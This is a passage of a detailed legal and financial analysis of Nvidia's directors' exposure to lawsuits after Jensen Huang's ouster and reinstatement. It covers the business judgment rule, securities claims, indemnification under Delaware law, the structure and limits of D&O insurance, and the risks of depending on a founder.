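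A later administration could also take a different view. The government generally has five years to bring criminal charges or seek civil fines, so a president taking office in January 2029 would still have more than a year to act on sales from the spring of 2025. A pardon would prevent that president from prosecuting the conduct it covered, but it could cover only federal crimes.

At the 3 December hearing, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for the committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors, according to Mollman and Feldman. The directors' testimony could show what officials told them and how closely they questioned it.

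### Whether Huang's return undoes the board's response

By accepting Huang's resignation, the board gained useful evidence for its defence. Under the 2023 McDonald's ruling, directors who respond to a problem once they know about it are unlikely to be liable for ignoring it. Jennis now argues that the reinstatement shows the opposite, because a board that restores a chief executive who lied to it "has shown that it will not act against him".

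His argument has some force, but besides accepting the resignation, the board opened an investigation, created an export control committee and decided to hire a compliance chief, and none of those steps ended when Huang returned. Directors must respond in good faith, but they can choose a mild response. The McDonald's directors disciplined the company's head of human resources over sexual harassment but initially let him keep his job, and the court treated this as a business decision.

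The reinstatement also cannot change what the directors knew in 2025. At most, it is circumstantial evidence that they were too deferential to Huang all along.

The reinstatement could matter more in any future case. Until November, the directors could say they had no particular reason to distrust Huang. They now know that he hid a relationship with a customer's executive, and they have put him back in charge of a company whose export compliance is under investigation. According to The Jerusalem Post, Jennis complains that they have left "the person whose word is now in question" as Nvidia's main public voice. If Huang makes another misleading statement about exports, the directors will find it much harder to say they trusted him in good faith.

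Governance experts quoted in *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) think the board has increased its legal exposure. Charles Elson, formerly of the University of Delaware, said the decision would harm Nvidia and its shareholders, and that the directors "will be responsible". He predicted "a lot of plaintiff lawsuits". Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, asked what constraints the board could still put on Huang's behaviour. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale told CNBC that the whole board should resign.

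Elson was right that more lawsuits would follow. But most of this criticism is about how well the directors governed Nvidia, and Delaware courts hold directors to a much lower standard when deciding whether they must pay damages.

### The business judgment rule

Courts are very reluctant to interfere with a board's choice of chief executive because it is one of the board's most basic jobs. Disney dismissed its president, Michael Ovitz, after 14 months and paid him about $130 million in severance. Its directors won the resulting lawsuit after a full trial, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 2006. The business judgment rule would protect Nvidia's directors in the same way, provided they were informed, free of conflicts and acting in good faith.

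The directors' weakest point is whether they were informed when they voted to reinstate Huang. According to *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (Kahl, 2026), they voted on Sunday 22 November, five days after Harvey Jones, the chair, had ruled out Huang's return and before their own investigation was finished. Bloomberg reported that they had not consulted Nvidia's senior leadership. Linda Ford, who heads the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, said shareholders would want to know what had changed.

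Acting quickly would not by itself make the directors liable. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had seen no documents supporting the price. Nvidia's directors say they met with Huang several times and heard from senior officials, and they had outside lawyers to consult. Even if a court found them grossly negligent, the usual charter clause would spare them from paying damages for it.

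A harder problem is that the board's reasons for Huang's departure and reinstatement do not match. On 17 November, Jones told investors that Huang had resigned after disclosing behaviour "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms". The 23 November release based his reinstatement on the government's security assurance and the board's satisfaction with his candour. Kahl points out that Nvidia had not publicly removed Huang as a security risk, so the assurance addressed a concern that was absent from the first announcement. The board did not explain why the breach of the code no longer mattered.

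In an explanation that favours the board, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried argues in *Harvard Law professor* (2026) that the directors probably let Huang go because they feared Washington would pursue Nvidia for endangering national security. On this view, they reversed their decision because Trump's statement that there was no such risk changed the facts. Fried also argues that company policies exist to protect shareholders, so it would make little sense to destroy $1 trillion in value to enforce them. He expects a pay cut and a reprimand instead. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, likewise told Kahn that Huang's absence had harmed Nvidia more than his return would.

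Fried's explanation would probably satisfy a Delaware judge. Directors may consider how the government will treat their company, and they may yield to a president if they honestly believe that is best for the company. Jones said the reinstatement was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. The rule would not protect the directors if they had brought Huang back in exchange for leniency towards themselves. Jackson suspects they wanted a promise that the government would take no action against Nvidia over Megaspeed, but his evidence is mainly the speed of the reversal. Such a promise would have benefited the company as well as its directors.

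The share price helps the board less than Fried suggests. Fried calls the rehiring one of the best governance decisions ever, measured by shareholder value. By 7 December, the shares were trading at around $130, about 22% below their midday price on the day Huang returned and only slightly above their last close before his return. Nvidia had announced its late quarterly report in the meantime, so the fall does not prove that the decision was wrong. In any case, a court would judge the decision by what the directors knew when they voted. Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins, told the Associated Press that shareholders should demand a new board. Replacing directors is the usual remedy when the business judgment rule protects a bad decision.

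### Investors who sold after the chair ruled out a return

Some investors sold their shares after Jones said on 17 November that the board "does not intend" to reinstate Huang. Anyone who sold at the close on 20 November received about $125.50 a share, and the price reached $166.60 by midday on the next trading day. None of the suits already described covers this loss, because Kistenmacher's class period ends on 12 November and the derivative suits seek money for Nvidia.

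Rule 10b-5 protects sellers as well as buyers, so these investors could sue. They would have to show that Jones's statement was false or misleading when he made it. A later change of mind does not make a stated intention a lie, so the sellers would need evidence that on 17 November the board was already considering Huang's return, or that Jones misdescribed its position. Federal law also protects companies' statements about future plans, especially those with suitable warnings.

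If the board's meetings with Huang began before 17 November, Jones's statement may have been misleading from the start. If they began afterwards, the directors may have been reconsidering while investors were still selling in reliance on it. Jackson reports that, shortly before the reinstatement, the board had turned down an offer from Huang to return, which suggests that its earlier refusal was genuine.

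Companies generally do not have to announce every change in their thinking. The sellers' best precedent is *In re Time Warner Securities Litigation* (1993), which involved a company that had publicised its search for investment partners to reduce its debt. The federal appeals court in New York held that the company might have had to disclose that it was also seriously considering a share sale that would dilute existing investors. Nvidia had similarly announced one plan, a search for a new chief executive, and may have been considering another. The decision does not bind judges in California, and Nvidia's board had only a few days to make an announcement.

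Fried's defence of the board could also help the sellers. If the directors removed Huang because they feared the government, Jones gave investors an incomplete reason when he cited the code of conduct. An investor who knew the real reason might have realised that an assurance from Trump could lead the board to reinstate Huang. The Supreme Court held in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991) that investors can bring a securities claim over a false statement of directors' reasons, although that case concerned a proxy statement.

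Even a successful claim might be worth little, because the 90-day cap also applies to sellers. They can recover no more than the average price over the 90 days after the correction minus the price they received. If Nvidia's shares averaged $135 over that period, someone who sold at $125.50 could recover at most $9.50 a share, although the price rose by about $41 when Huang returned.

### The independent directors' investigation

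Huang returned as chief executive and director while the independent directors and their law firm, Wachtell, were still investigating. Nvidia says he "fully supports" the inquiry and will cooperate, according to Bomey. The committee can exclude him from its work, but many of its likely witnesses work for him. He has had as many as 60 direct reports. Tim Teter, the general counsel whose testimony contradicts Huang's, again works under him. Employees may be less willing to criticise Huang now that he has survived a scandal.

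The inquiry's unclear scope is another weakness. Nvidia describes it as an investigation of a "foreign intelligence effort", but Kahl notes that the company has not said whether it also covers the conduct Jones gave as the reason for Huang's resignation. A report could clear Huang of leaking secrets without answering the questions about his honesty and the board's oversight.

The committee is not a special litigation committee, which can ask a court to dismiss a derivative suit. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), a board that cannot fairly decide whether to sue may let a committee of independent directors investigate the shareholders' claims and make that decision. To have the suit dismissed, a special litigation committee must prove that it was independent, acted in good faith and had a reasonable basis for its conclusion. The judge may then also apply their own judgment about what is best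 for the company.

Nvidia has said its committee will investigate, but has not mentioned giving it control over lawsuits. The board could try to give it that power, but the committee's members all voted to reinstate Huang and would be judging their own decision. Delaware judges examine such conflicts closely. In *Oracle* (2003), the Court of Chancery refused a committee's request to dismiss a suit because the committee's two members were Stanford professors and several defendants had close ties to the university. Nvidia would have a better chance of getting a suit dismissed if it appointed new directors with no connection to Huang or the November vote.

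The existing inquiry's findings can still help or hurt the board in court. Columbia law professor Eric Talley told the *New York Times*, in comments Kahl repeats, that the reinstatement was a decision to "roll the dice" on the inquiry's results. Findings that support Huang would make the reinstatement easier to defend, though shareholders could dispute them. If Wachtell finds that he misled the board about Megaspeed and the directors take no action, shareholders could accuse them of ignoring a warning from their own lawyers. Ignoring such a finding would be much stronger evidence of bad faith than ignoring a newspaper report or a short seller's allegations.

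## Who pays: indemnification and Nvidia's insurance

When someone sues an Nvidia director or executive over their work, Nvidia normally pays the person's legal costs and, where the law allows, any settlement or judgment. This is called indemnification. Insurance pays some of what the company cannot or will not pay, and the individual owes the rest. Nvidia's insurance reportedly covers only individuals, so the company must pay claims against itself with its own money.

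### What Nvidia can pay for its directors

Section 145 of Delaware's company statute has separate rules for suits by outsiders and suits on the company's behalf. In a suit by outsiders, such as the investors' class action, a company may pay a director's or officer's legal costs, fines, settlements and judgments. The person must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that they were serving the company's interests, or at least not harming them. Settling a case does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith, so Nvidia could pay to settle the class action on Huang's behalf if it decided that he had met the standard.

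In a derivative suit, the statute lets the company pay only expenses, mainly lawyers' fees. It generally cannot pay the settlement or judgment, because that money goes to the company itself. If a court ordered Nvidia's directors to pay Nvidia $100 million and Nvidia reimbursed them, the directors would lose nothing and Nvidia would be left with the cost of the lawsuit. If a court finds a director liable to the company, the company cannot pay even that director's legal costs unless the court decides that this would be fair.

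Defendants need lawyers before a case is decided, so companies usually pay their legal bills as they arrive. Current directors and officers must first promise to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled to it. The law firm MoFo notes that most public companies bind themselves to pay these costs in advance, although the statute permits this without requiring it.

Huang's return slightly changed the terms on which Nvidia can pay his legal costs. Delaware lets a company pay a former officer's costs on any terms it chooses, but as a current officer Huang must promise to repay them.

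His return also affects who decides whether he acted in good faith. For a current director or officer, that decision is up to the directors who are not defendants, a committee of them, independent lawyers or the shareholders. Only Nvidia and Huang are defendants in the class action, so the other directors could decide, but they would be judging the good faith of a chief executive they have just reinstated. If Wachtell, the law firm running the board's investigation, finds that he misled the directors about Megaspeed, they will struggle to justify paying a settlement for him.

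Nvidia might still owe Huang his legal costs. Delaware requires companies to pay the costs of directors and senior officers who succeed "on the merits or otherwise", and a federal appeals court in New York read those words broadly in *Waltuch v. Conticommodity* (1996). Investors had accused a commodities trader of manipulating the silver market. His employer paid more than $35 million to settle, and the investors dropped their claims against him though he paid them nothing. The court counted this as success and made the employer pay his $1.2 million in legal costs without asking whether he had acted in good faith. Huang could make the same argument if Nvidia pays the whole class action settlement.

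Individuals must pay some penalties themselves. SEC settlements normally bar people from having an employer or insurer pay their civil fines. In *Cohen v. Viray* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York held that a company could not indemnify its former chief executive and finance chief for bonuses and profits from share sales that they might have to repay after a restatement. Huang and Colette Kress would probably have to repay such money themselves if Nvidia restated its accounts because of misconduct.

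### How directors-and-officers insurance works

Directors-and-officers insurance covers claims over how directors and executives ran a company. A standard policy has three parts:

| Part | Who receives the money | When it pays | Does the company pay a first share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | Individual directors and officers | The company cannot or does not indemnify them | Usually not |
| Side B | The company | It has indemnified its directors or officers | Yes |
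| Side C | The company | Investors bring a securities claim against the company itself | Yes |

A retention is the part of a loss that the company pays before its insurer pays anything. At a large company it can be several million dollars, and accepting a higher retention usually lowers the premium.

Side A matters most in derivative suits, because Delaware lets a company buy insurance for liabilities it could not lawfully indemnify. The insurer pays, which avoids the circular payment. The company has paid the premiums, but it receives far more from a large settlement than the cover cost that year.

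Side A coverage can also pay when a company refuses to indemnify someone it could lawfully have indemnified. The insurer will then often try to recover the money from the company, so a board cannot easily save cash by refusing.

The three parts usually share one limit on the total the insurers will pay, so a class action against the company can use up the money before the directors need it. A 2020 brochure by the insurer Chubb describes a company whose ordinary cover ran out while it was settling a securities suit for $200 million. Its directors and officers also faced a derivative suit, which ended in governance reforms and a $9.5 million award to the shareholders' lawyers. A separate Side A policy paid $6.65 million of that award.

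Many companies buy such a policy to protect their directors from a shared limit. According to a guide by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) and the broker Aon, these policies often have fewer exclusions and can also pay when an underlying insurer refuses to or becomes insolvent.

Insurers rarely want to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on one company, so brokers build a tower of policies. The primary insurer pays first. Each insurer above it, called an excess insurer, pays only after the policies below have reached their limits. In a hypothetical $100 million tower with four layers of $25 million, a $60 million settlement would cost the bottom two insurers $25 million each, the third $10 million, and the fourth nothing.

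A $950 million tower would need 38 layers of $25 million each. Excess policies usually copy most of the primary policy's wording, but each insurer can decide for itself whether a claim qualifies, and one refusal can delay payment from the layers above. In *Qualcomm v. Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's* (2008), a California appeals court held that an excess insurer owed Qualcomm nothing because Qualcomm had accepted less than the full limit from the insurer below. Many newer policies let the policyholder pay the difference itself.

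### The cover Nvidia bought and the cover it lacks

The trade publication *The Insurer* reported on 14 November that Nvidia had up to $950 million of cover for its directors and officers. According to Claims Journal, it also reported that Nvidia had no insurance for its own defence costs, settlements and judgments in securities cases. The *Financial Times* put the directors' and officers' cover at up to $900 million, citing two people familiar with the policy. Neither publication has published the policy, so the difference remains unexplained.

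The *Financial Times* report added that Nvidia had bought only Side A. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia exposed to massive lawsuits following CEO ouster* repeats this and names Beazley, AIG and Chubb among the insurers. The lack of Side B has received less attention than the lack of Side C, but it also costs Nvidia money, because the company cannot recover what it spends on lawyers for Huang, Kress and the outside directors, even in suits where it does not have to pay damages itself.

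Few public companies make this choice. In a 2018 survey by the broker WTW, about 91% of public companies reported buying dedicated directors-and-officers insurance, and more than 80% bought Sides B and C as well as Side A. More recently, Aaron LeMarquand of the law firm Stewarts told the *Financial Times* that almost all large American public companies buy Side C, according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026).

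Rik Goyton, who leads the directors-and-officers practice at the insurance and risk management business CAC, thinks Nvidia's size explains its decision. Nvidia's balance sheet is larger than those of many insurers, so he considers it reasonable to conclude that the company "did not see value" in the cover on offer. This is an outside expert's inference, as Nvidia did not comment.

The figures support Goyton. The $290 million settlement of the cryptocurrency suit equals less than 0.6% of Nvidia's cash reserves of more than $50 billion. A small company might need Side C to survive a securities case, but Nvidia could pay such a settlement without borrowing. Premiums also cover the insurer's own costs and profit, so a company that can absorb its losses may save money over time by not buying Side C.

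The argument is weaker for a multibillion-dollar loss, but insurance would not help much with a loss that large either. Even $950 million of Side C coverage, if Nvidia could have bought that much, would have paid only about 13% of a settlement as large as Enron's.

The missing cover may leave Nvidia's directors better protected. At most companies, directors share a policy limit with the company, and a class action settlement might use it up first. Nvidia's Side A insurance doesn't cover claims against Nvidia itself. The gap mainly hurts shareholders, who own the company that must pay.

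### Three worked cases

The sums in these two cases are hypothetical. In the first, Nvidia settles a class action for $1 billion after spending $40 million on lawyers for itself and Huang. In the second, the directors settle a derivative suit for $300 million after Nvidia has spent $30 million on their defence, and the court awards the shareholders' lawyers $60 million of the settlement.

The third case is a derivative suit in which the court finds that an executive committed deliberate fraud and enters a $500 million judgment against the executive, who has no appeals left. Nvidia had advanced $20 million for the executive's defence. For simplicity, this case leaves out the fee for the shareholders' lawyers.

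| | Nvidia | Side A insurers | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class action settlement | Pays $1.04 billion | Pay nothing | Pay nothing |
| Derivative settlement | Receives $300 million and pays $90 million, a net gain of $210 million | Pay $300 million | Pay nothing |
| Judgment after a finding of fraud | Receives $500 million in damages and $20 million in repaid legal costs | Pay nothing | The executive pays $520 million |

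The class action is the simplest of the three, because Nvidia owes the money and has no insurance for it. If Nvidia had bought $300 million of Side B and C cover with a $10 million retention, its insurers would have paid $300 million and Nvidia would have paid $740 million.

Shareholders bear this cost as owners of the company. Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so $1.04 billion comes to about four cents a share. Some investors who receive the settlement will still own Nvidia shares and will in effect pay part of their own compensation. Investors who have sold their shares will do better because the remaining shareholders will fund their payments.

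The insurers pay the derivative settlement because Delaware law prevents Nvidia from paying it. They do not pay the directors' legal fees, because Nvidia may lawfully do so. The directors could settle without spending their own money or admitting wrongdoing, which gives them a strong reason to accept an offer below the policy limit.

In the fraud case, the executive loses every source of protection. The executive did not act in good faith, so Nvidia cannot indemnify them and can demand its $20 million back. The finding of deliberate fraud also lets the insurers refuse to pay. The executive might not have $520 million, so Nvidia might recover only part of what it won.

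If investors had instead won the fraud judgment in a class action, Nvidia would probably be liable alongside its executive, so the investors could collect the whole sum from the company. Nvidia would then have to try to recover a share from the executive.

The first two cases can also combine. Claims Journal notes that derivative plaintiffs could seek to recover the cost of a class action settlement. If Nvidia paid investors $1 billion, Steve Schnipper and the other derivative plaintiffs could demand that the directors repay it, and Side A insurers might then fund part of a loss that Nvidia had chosen not to insure. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that each director had breached a duty and that the breach caused the payment. Even so, Nvidia's insurers have a reason to care how much Nvidia pays in a class action that they do not cover.

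### What could limit or defeat the cover

Nvidia's policy wording is not public, so its insurers may have agreed to different terms from the standard ones described here.

Almost all policies exclude deliberate fraud, deliberate crimes and profits a person was not entitled to. In modern policies, the exclusion usually applies only after a final court decision that nobody can appeal. Many policies also require that decision to come from the underlying lawsuit, so an insurer cannot start a separate case to prove that its customer committed fraud. Until then, insurers must keep paying for any defence they cover, though they may be able to recover the money later.

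Delaware law sets similar terms for captive insurers, which companies own and use to insure themselves. A captive's policy must exclude deliberate fraud, but only if a final decision in the underlying case has established it.

The timing of a settlement can therefore decide who pays. *RSUI Indemnity v. Murdock* (2021) arose after David Murdock, the chief executive of the fruit company Dole, took the company private. After a trial, a judge found that he and another executive had fraudulently pushed down the share price beforehand, and held them liable for more than $148 million. They settled before the court entered a final judgment. One of Dole's insurers refused to contribute, but the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against it, according to Business Law Today's *Delaware Continues Policyholder-Friendly Momentum on Key D&O Insurance Issues*. The court held that Delaware allows insurance for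 fraud, and that the policy's fraud exclusion did not apply because there was no final judgment.

The ruling makes the third worked case unlikely. If an Nvidia executive lost at trial, both the executive and the plaintiffs would have a strong reason to settle before the judgment became final, because a final judgment could eliminate the insurance the plaintiffs hoped to collect.

*Murdock* might not protect Nvidia's executives in a California court. California's insurance code forbids insurers to cover losses from a person's wilful acts. Like Nvidia, Dole was a Delaware company based in California, and the Delaware court applied Delaware law. A California judge might apply California's instead, so both sides would have a reason to file first in the court they preferred.

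Directors lose an oversight claim only if they acted in bad faith, so Nvidia could not indemnify them for the judgment. Side A might still cover it, because knowingly neglecting a duty is not obviously the same as committing the deliberate fraud or crime that the policy excludes. Coverage would depend on the policy's wording, particularly on whether it also excludes knowing violations of law.

The insurance is not well suited to the insider trading allegation. If a court ordered directors and executives to hand over profits from illegal share sales, the insurers would argue that the money had never belonged to the defendants. The $2 billion in alleged trades is therefore a poor guide to how much the insurers might pay.

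Many policies also exclude claims by one insured party against another, to stop a company from suing its own directors just to collect insurance. Policies usually exempt derivative suits that shareholders bring independently, but MoFo warns that the exclusion could still apply when a board's special litigation committee sues fellow directors. If Nvidia's board itself sued Huang after reading Wachtell's findings, less insurance could be available than if a shareholder brought the same claim.

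#### Prior knowledge and imputation

Insurers can sometimes refuse to pay a claim arising from facts the policyholder hid when applying for cover. They may rely on an exclusion for prior knowledge or try to cancel the policy retroactively, although many Side A policies rule out retroactive cancellation.

Newspapers had reported on the Megaspeed inquiry since October 2025, so insurers that renewed after that could hardly say Nvidia had concealed it. But few of them could have known about Huang's relationship with the Megaspeed executive or Nvidia's block on sales. If an application asked about circumstances that might lead to a claim, Nvidia's answer and when it gave it could matter a great deal.

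Directors who knew nothing would normally keep their cover. Most policies treat each person separately, so one person's fraud or knowledge does not count against another. Delaware requires captive insurers to apply this rule to their conduct exclusions. Policies more often attribute a chief executive's knowledge to the company, but that mainly affects cover Nvidia does not have. Huang could therefore lose his cover while Harvey Jones and the other outside directors keep theirs.

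#### Notice and related claims

A directors-and-officers policy normally covers claims made during the policy period, even if the events happened earlier. The company or the individual must notify the insurers of a claim promptly. They can also report circumstances that might lead to a claim, which ties any resulting claim to the current policy before the insurers can change the terms at renewal. Nvidia should have notified every insurer in its tower, including those in the top layers, because late notice can give an insurer grounds to refuse to pay.

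Policies usually treat related claims as a single claim made on the date of the first. This protects the directors if more shareholders sue next year over the same events, but all those suits would share one limit. Rob Jennis's suit partly concerns the reinstatement, a new decision that came after the first suits. If shareholders file similar suits after Nvidia renews its insurance, the directors may argue that those suits fall under the new policy, which has its own limit. The insurers on that policy would have an incentive to argue that the suits belong under the earlier one.

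#### Investigation costs

Nvidia may spend tens of millions of dollars on investigations before any court awards damages. Modern policies typically cover directors' and officers' own costs in an SEC investigation, according to MoFo, but most do not cover a company that faces an informal inquiry. NACD says insurers have become more willing to cover companies' costs in securities investigations before a formal claim. Insurers would normally add this as an extension to the company coverage that Nvidia lacks.

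Nvidia will therefore almost certainly pay Wachtell's fees and its own costs in answering the SEC, the Justice Department and Congress. It can also pay for lawyers to represent Huang, Kress and Tim Teter at interviews. Side A would matter for those costs only if Nvidia could not lawfully pay them or refused to.

### Whether $950 million is enough

The figure is larger than any derivative settlement on The D&O Diary's list, last updated in June 2025. The table gives the six largest settlements and three smaller ones that more closely resemble Nvidia's case. The Meta settlement came after that update.

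| Company | Year | Reported value | Subject or form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2023 | $735 million | Directors' pay; much of the value was returned stock and options |
| Alphabet | 2025 | $500 million | Alphabet's own spending on compliance over ten years |
| Alphabet | 2020 | $310 million | Alphabet's own spending after sexual harassment claims |
| Renren | 2021 | $300 million | An amount that could rise after a later adjustment |
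| American Realty Capital Partners | 2020 | $286 million | Claims against the property company's former managers and others |
| Activision Blizzard | 2014 | $275 million | A share purchase involving executives |
| Wells Fargo | 2019 | $240 million | Oversight of staff who opened fake accounts |
| Boeing | 2021 | $237.5 million | Oversight of aircraft safety |
| Meta | 2025 | $190 million | Oversight of users' privacy |

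The largest settlement totals are a poor guide to what insurers pay. In its two settlements, Alphabet promised to spend its own money on reforms and received no payment. Tesla's directors returned stock and options, so The D&O Diary (2023) expected the settlement's cash value to be substantially less than $735 million. Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, the law firm that brought the Tesla suit, valued the settlement at more than $919 million. That is just above the *Financial Times* figure for Nvidia's cover and just below the one in *The Insurer*, but an insurer would not have to pay for directors to return excessive awards.

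The oversight settlements are more useful. Wells Fargo's $240 million is about a quarter of $950 million, and Boeing's is almost the same size.

Meta's case is probably the best comparison, because it involved a very valuable technology company, a dominant founder and a compliance failure. Shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other directors of failing to stop privacy violations at Facebook. They also said the board had agreed to a $5 billion regulatory penalty to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The lawsuit was the first Caremark case to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), and the parties settled after one day of testimony in July 2025.

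Insurers will pay under Meta's $190 million settlement with shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), which reports that the shareholders originally sought at least $7 billion. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* gives the original demand as $8 billion. The settlement is less than 3% of either figure.

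Nvidia has not paid a penalty like Meta's $5 billion, so its shareholders have a smaller definite loss to claim. A settlement would have to be five times as large as Meta's to exhaust the $950 million of cover. The cover therefore looks ample to settle the oversight claims, even if the directors had to resolve several suits with it.

A judgment could be much larger. In 2009, an Alabama judge ordered Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, to pay the hospital company $2.876 billion over an accounting fraud. In 2011, the Delaware Court of Chancery awarded $1.262 billion in a case over Southern Peru Copper's purchase of a mining company from its controlling shareholder. Neither case shows that ordinary outside directors face billion-dollar judgments. Scrushy's involved the kind of fraud that insurance usually excludes once a decision is final, and the main target in Southern Peru was the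 controlling shareholder.

Damages under Jennis's theory about share repurchases would exceed the policy limit most easily. Overpaying by 5% on the whole $290 billion plan would have cost Nvidia about $14 billion, or 15 times the insurance. No settlement on the list comes close, and the theory has many gaps, including how much Nvidia overpaid. Plaintiffs can still use a large theoretical claim to argue for a settlement near the policy limit, especially now that newspapers have published it.

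Outside directors very rarely pay damages or legal costs from their own money. *Outside Director Liability*, by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006), found 13 cases at American public companies in 25 years. Several involved insolvent companies with too little insurance, such as Enron and WorldCom. Nvidia is solvent and its directors have unusually high cover, so their personal wealth is probably safe unless a court finds deliberate wrongdoing.

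### Huang's personal exposure

Huang faces a greater theoretical risk than the other directors because investors have sued him directly for securities fraud. The shareholder lawyer Joel Fleming says this exposure is "theoretically much larger than $950 million", the most that Nvidia's insurers would pay. Under federal law, a defendant who knowingly committed fraud can be liable for all the investors' damages, while one who was reckless usually owes only a share of them.

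Huang is also rich enough to be worth pursuing. The $26 billion in shares linked to his family trusts is more than 27 times the insurance limit, although the trusts could make some of his wealth harder to reach.

Fleming nevertheless expects investors to seek the money from Nvidia first, because the company is a defendant in the same case and can pay from its cash reserves. A settlement would normally end the claims against Huang too. Investors who insisted on collecting from him personally would have to spend longer in court and prove more about what he knew, usually for no extra money.

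Huang's own liability would matter more if investors proved his knowledge but not Nvidia's, or if the court held that Nvidia was not responsible for something he had said. Investors could then collect only from him and any insurance that still applied. Nvidia could indemnify him if he had acted in good faith, but a finding that he had knowingly deceived investors would make that almost impossible. Side A insurance might pay up to its limit until that finding became final, which would give Huang and the investors another reason to settle before then.

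## What insurers say about founders and about ties between AI companies

Ryan Canning of Westfield Specialty, an American insurer, thinks insurance brokers need to look closely at how companies oversee their founders and at the financial ties between AI companies. He gave this advice to Snape (2026) for *Nvidia turmoil sharpens D&O scrutiny, spotlights founder-led company risks*, which Insurance Business published on 24 November, the day after Nvidia announced Huang's return. Westfield Specialty (2021) named Canning a senior vice-president and eastern regional leader for management liability, the field that includes directors-and-officers insurance.

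Brokers buy cover for a company and present the company to underwriters, who decide whether to insure it, how much cover to offer and what to charge. A broker who has never asked how a board supervises its founder will struggle to answer an underwriter's questions about that supervision.

Canning's employer, Westfield Specialty, sells the insurance he is discussing. Its premiums across all its business rose 27.2% to $1.82 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while larger rivals were cutting back (Recamara, 2026, *Westfield Specialty grows 27% as rivals pull back in softening market*). Brokers also earn more when worried boards buy more cover, and Kevin LaCroix of The D&O Diary is an executive at a wholesale insurance broker (RT Specialty, 2026). Their warnings may still be right, but a change in what insurers charge or exclude would be better evidence of concern than an interview.

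### How dependence on a founder becomes a legal claim

Lenin Lopez of Woodruff Sawyer, a broker owned by Gallagher, argued in April 2026 that the danger usually comes from concentrated power rather than from the founder. One person may control strategy, speak for the company, dominate the board and decide when to leave. This can work well while results are good, but when they worsen, plaintiffs can describe informal reporting lines as weak controls and a trusting board as lacking independence.

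Lopez divides the resulting claims into those about disclosure, oversight and transactions. In a hypothetical example, a founder promises that a new chip will ship in spring. The head of engineering doubts it but reports only to the founder, so the directors never hear of these doubts. When the chip is late and the shares fall, investors sue over the promise, and other shareholders sue the directors for having no way to learn of the problem. If the company then runs short of money and sells itself in a hurry, shareholders may also challenge the price.

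Poor succession planning can make each of these claims more expensive. Without a credible replacement, a board has a reason to keep a founder it no longer trusts, and investors have a reason to sell when the founder leaves. But poor planning rarely makes directors liable by itself, because courts treat the choice of a chief executive as a business decision. A claim becomes more plausible if the company told shareholders it had a plan when it had none.

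When a company's share price depends on one person, information about that person also matters more to investors. Nvidia's shares rose 31% on the day Huang returned. Investors can cite that rise to argue that anything likely to make him lose his job was material, even if the same conduct by a less important executive would not have been.

Lopez gives three examples of SEC enforcement without naming the companies. One matches the agency's 2025 settlement with Vince McMahon, the former head of World Wrestling Entertainment. The SEC found that McMahon had signed two settlement agreements worth $10.5 million on the company's behalf without telling its board, lawyers, accountants or auditor, which caused errors in its accounts. He paid a $400,000 fine and returned about $1.3 million to the company, without admitting or denying the findings. A concealed relationship can become an accounting problem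 if it leads to payments the finance team doesn't know about. No public evidence suggests this happened at Nvidia.

Another of Lopez's examples matches the SEC's 2018 settlement with Tesla and Elon Musk over Musk's tweets about taking the company private. Tesla and Musk each paid $20 million. Musk also had to step down as chairman for at least three years, and Tesla had to add two independent directors and supervise his public statements. Such reforms could matter more to a founder than a fine.

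Lawyers increasingly sue boards for poor oversight after a single bad event. The reinsurance broker Howden Re reports in *The shifting sands of securities litigation* (2025) that plaintiffs' firms have had growing success with such suits after wildfires, data breaches, product recalls and plane crashes. It distinguishes these cases from traditional suits over false accounts. The suits against Nvidia's directors began in much the same way, though after a more unusual event, a report of a foreign intelligence operation.

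### How dependent Nvidia was on Huang

Lopez lists warning signs that a founder has too much power. Nvidia has some of them:

| Warning sign | Evidence at Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Public statements more confident than the facts | Nvidia said it had "no evidence of diversion" four months after blocking sales to Megaspeed, though the statement may have been accurate |
| Finance or legal leaders left out of decisions | Huang reportedly misled Tim Teter, the general counsel, about his relationship with the Megaspeed executive, but Teter says Huang accepted his advice to block sales |
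| Frequent departures among senior managers | Colette Kress has been chief financial officer since 2013 |
| Delayed succession planning | The board appointed Kress only as interim chief executive and began a search |
| Informal management | Huang has had up to 60 direct reports, and Nvidia had no chief compliance officer |

The evidence on succession is the clearest. The board had an executive who could take over immediately but no permanent successor ready to replace Huang, who had run the company for 33 years. Nvidia may have had a confidential plan that named candidates, and boards often consider outsiders even when they have such a plan. If a plan existed, it did not reassure investors, who sold heavily during the search.

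Huang has defended his large number of direct reports by saying it removes layers of management and spreads information quickly. He avoids regular one-to-one meetings and prefers to discuss problems in front of a group. This could help compliance, because it is harder to hide a problem that dozens of executives have heard about. But Huang has 60 direct reports, so even if he spent a 60-hour week only on individual meetings, each would get one hour. Huang learns a great deal under this structure, but the board has few other executives who see the whole company.

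Long service on the board, such as Harvey Jones's 33 years, is a weaker warning sign. Directors who have worked with a founder for decades may defer to him, or may know him well enough to disagree. Two of the three members of the new export control committee joined the board much later, Stephen Neal in 2019 and John Dabiri in 2020, and both still voted to reinstate Huang.

Nvidia had no chief compliance officer, but it had trade compliance and national security teams, and its general counsel was involved in the decision to block Megaspeed. A separate compliance chief can give the board a source of information besides the chief executive and the company's lawyer, which would have been useful when the information concerned Huang himself.

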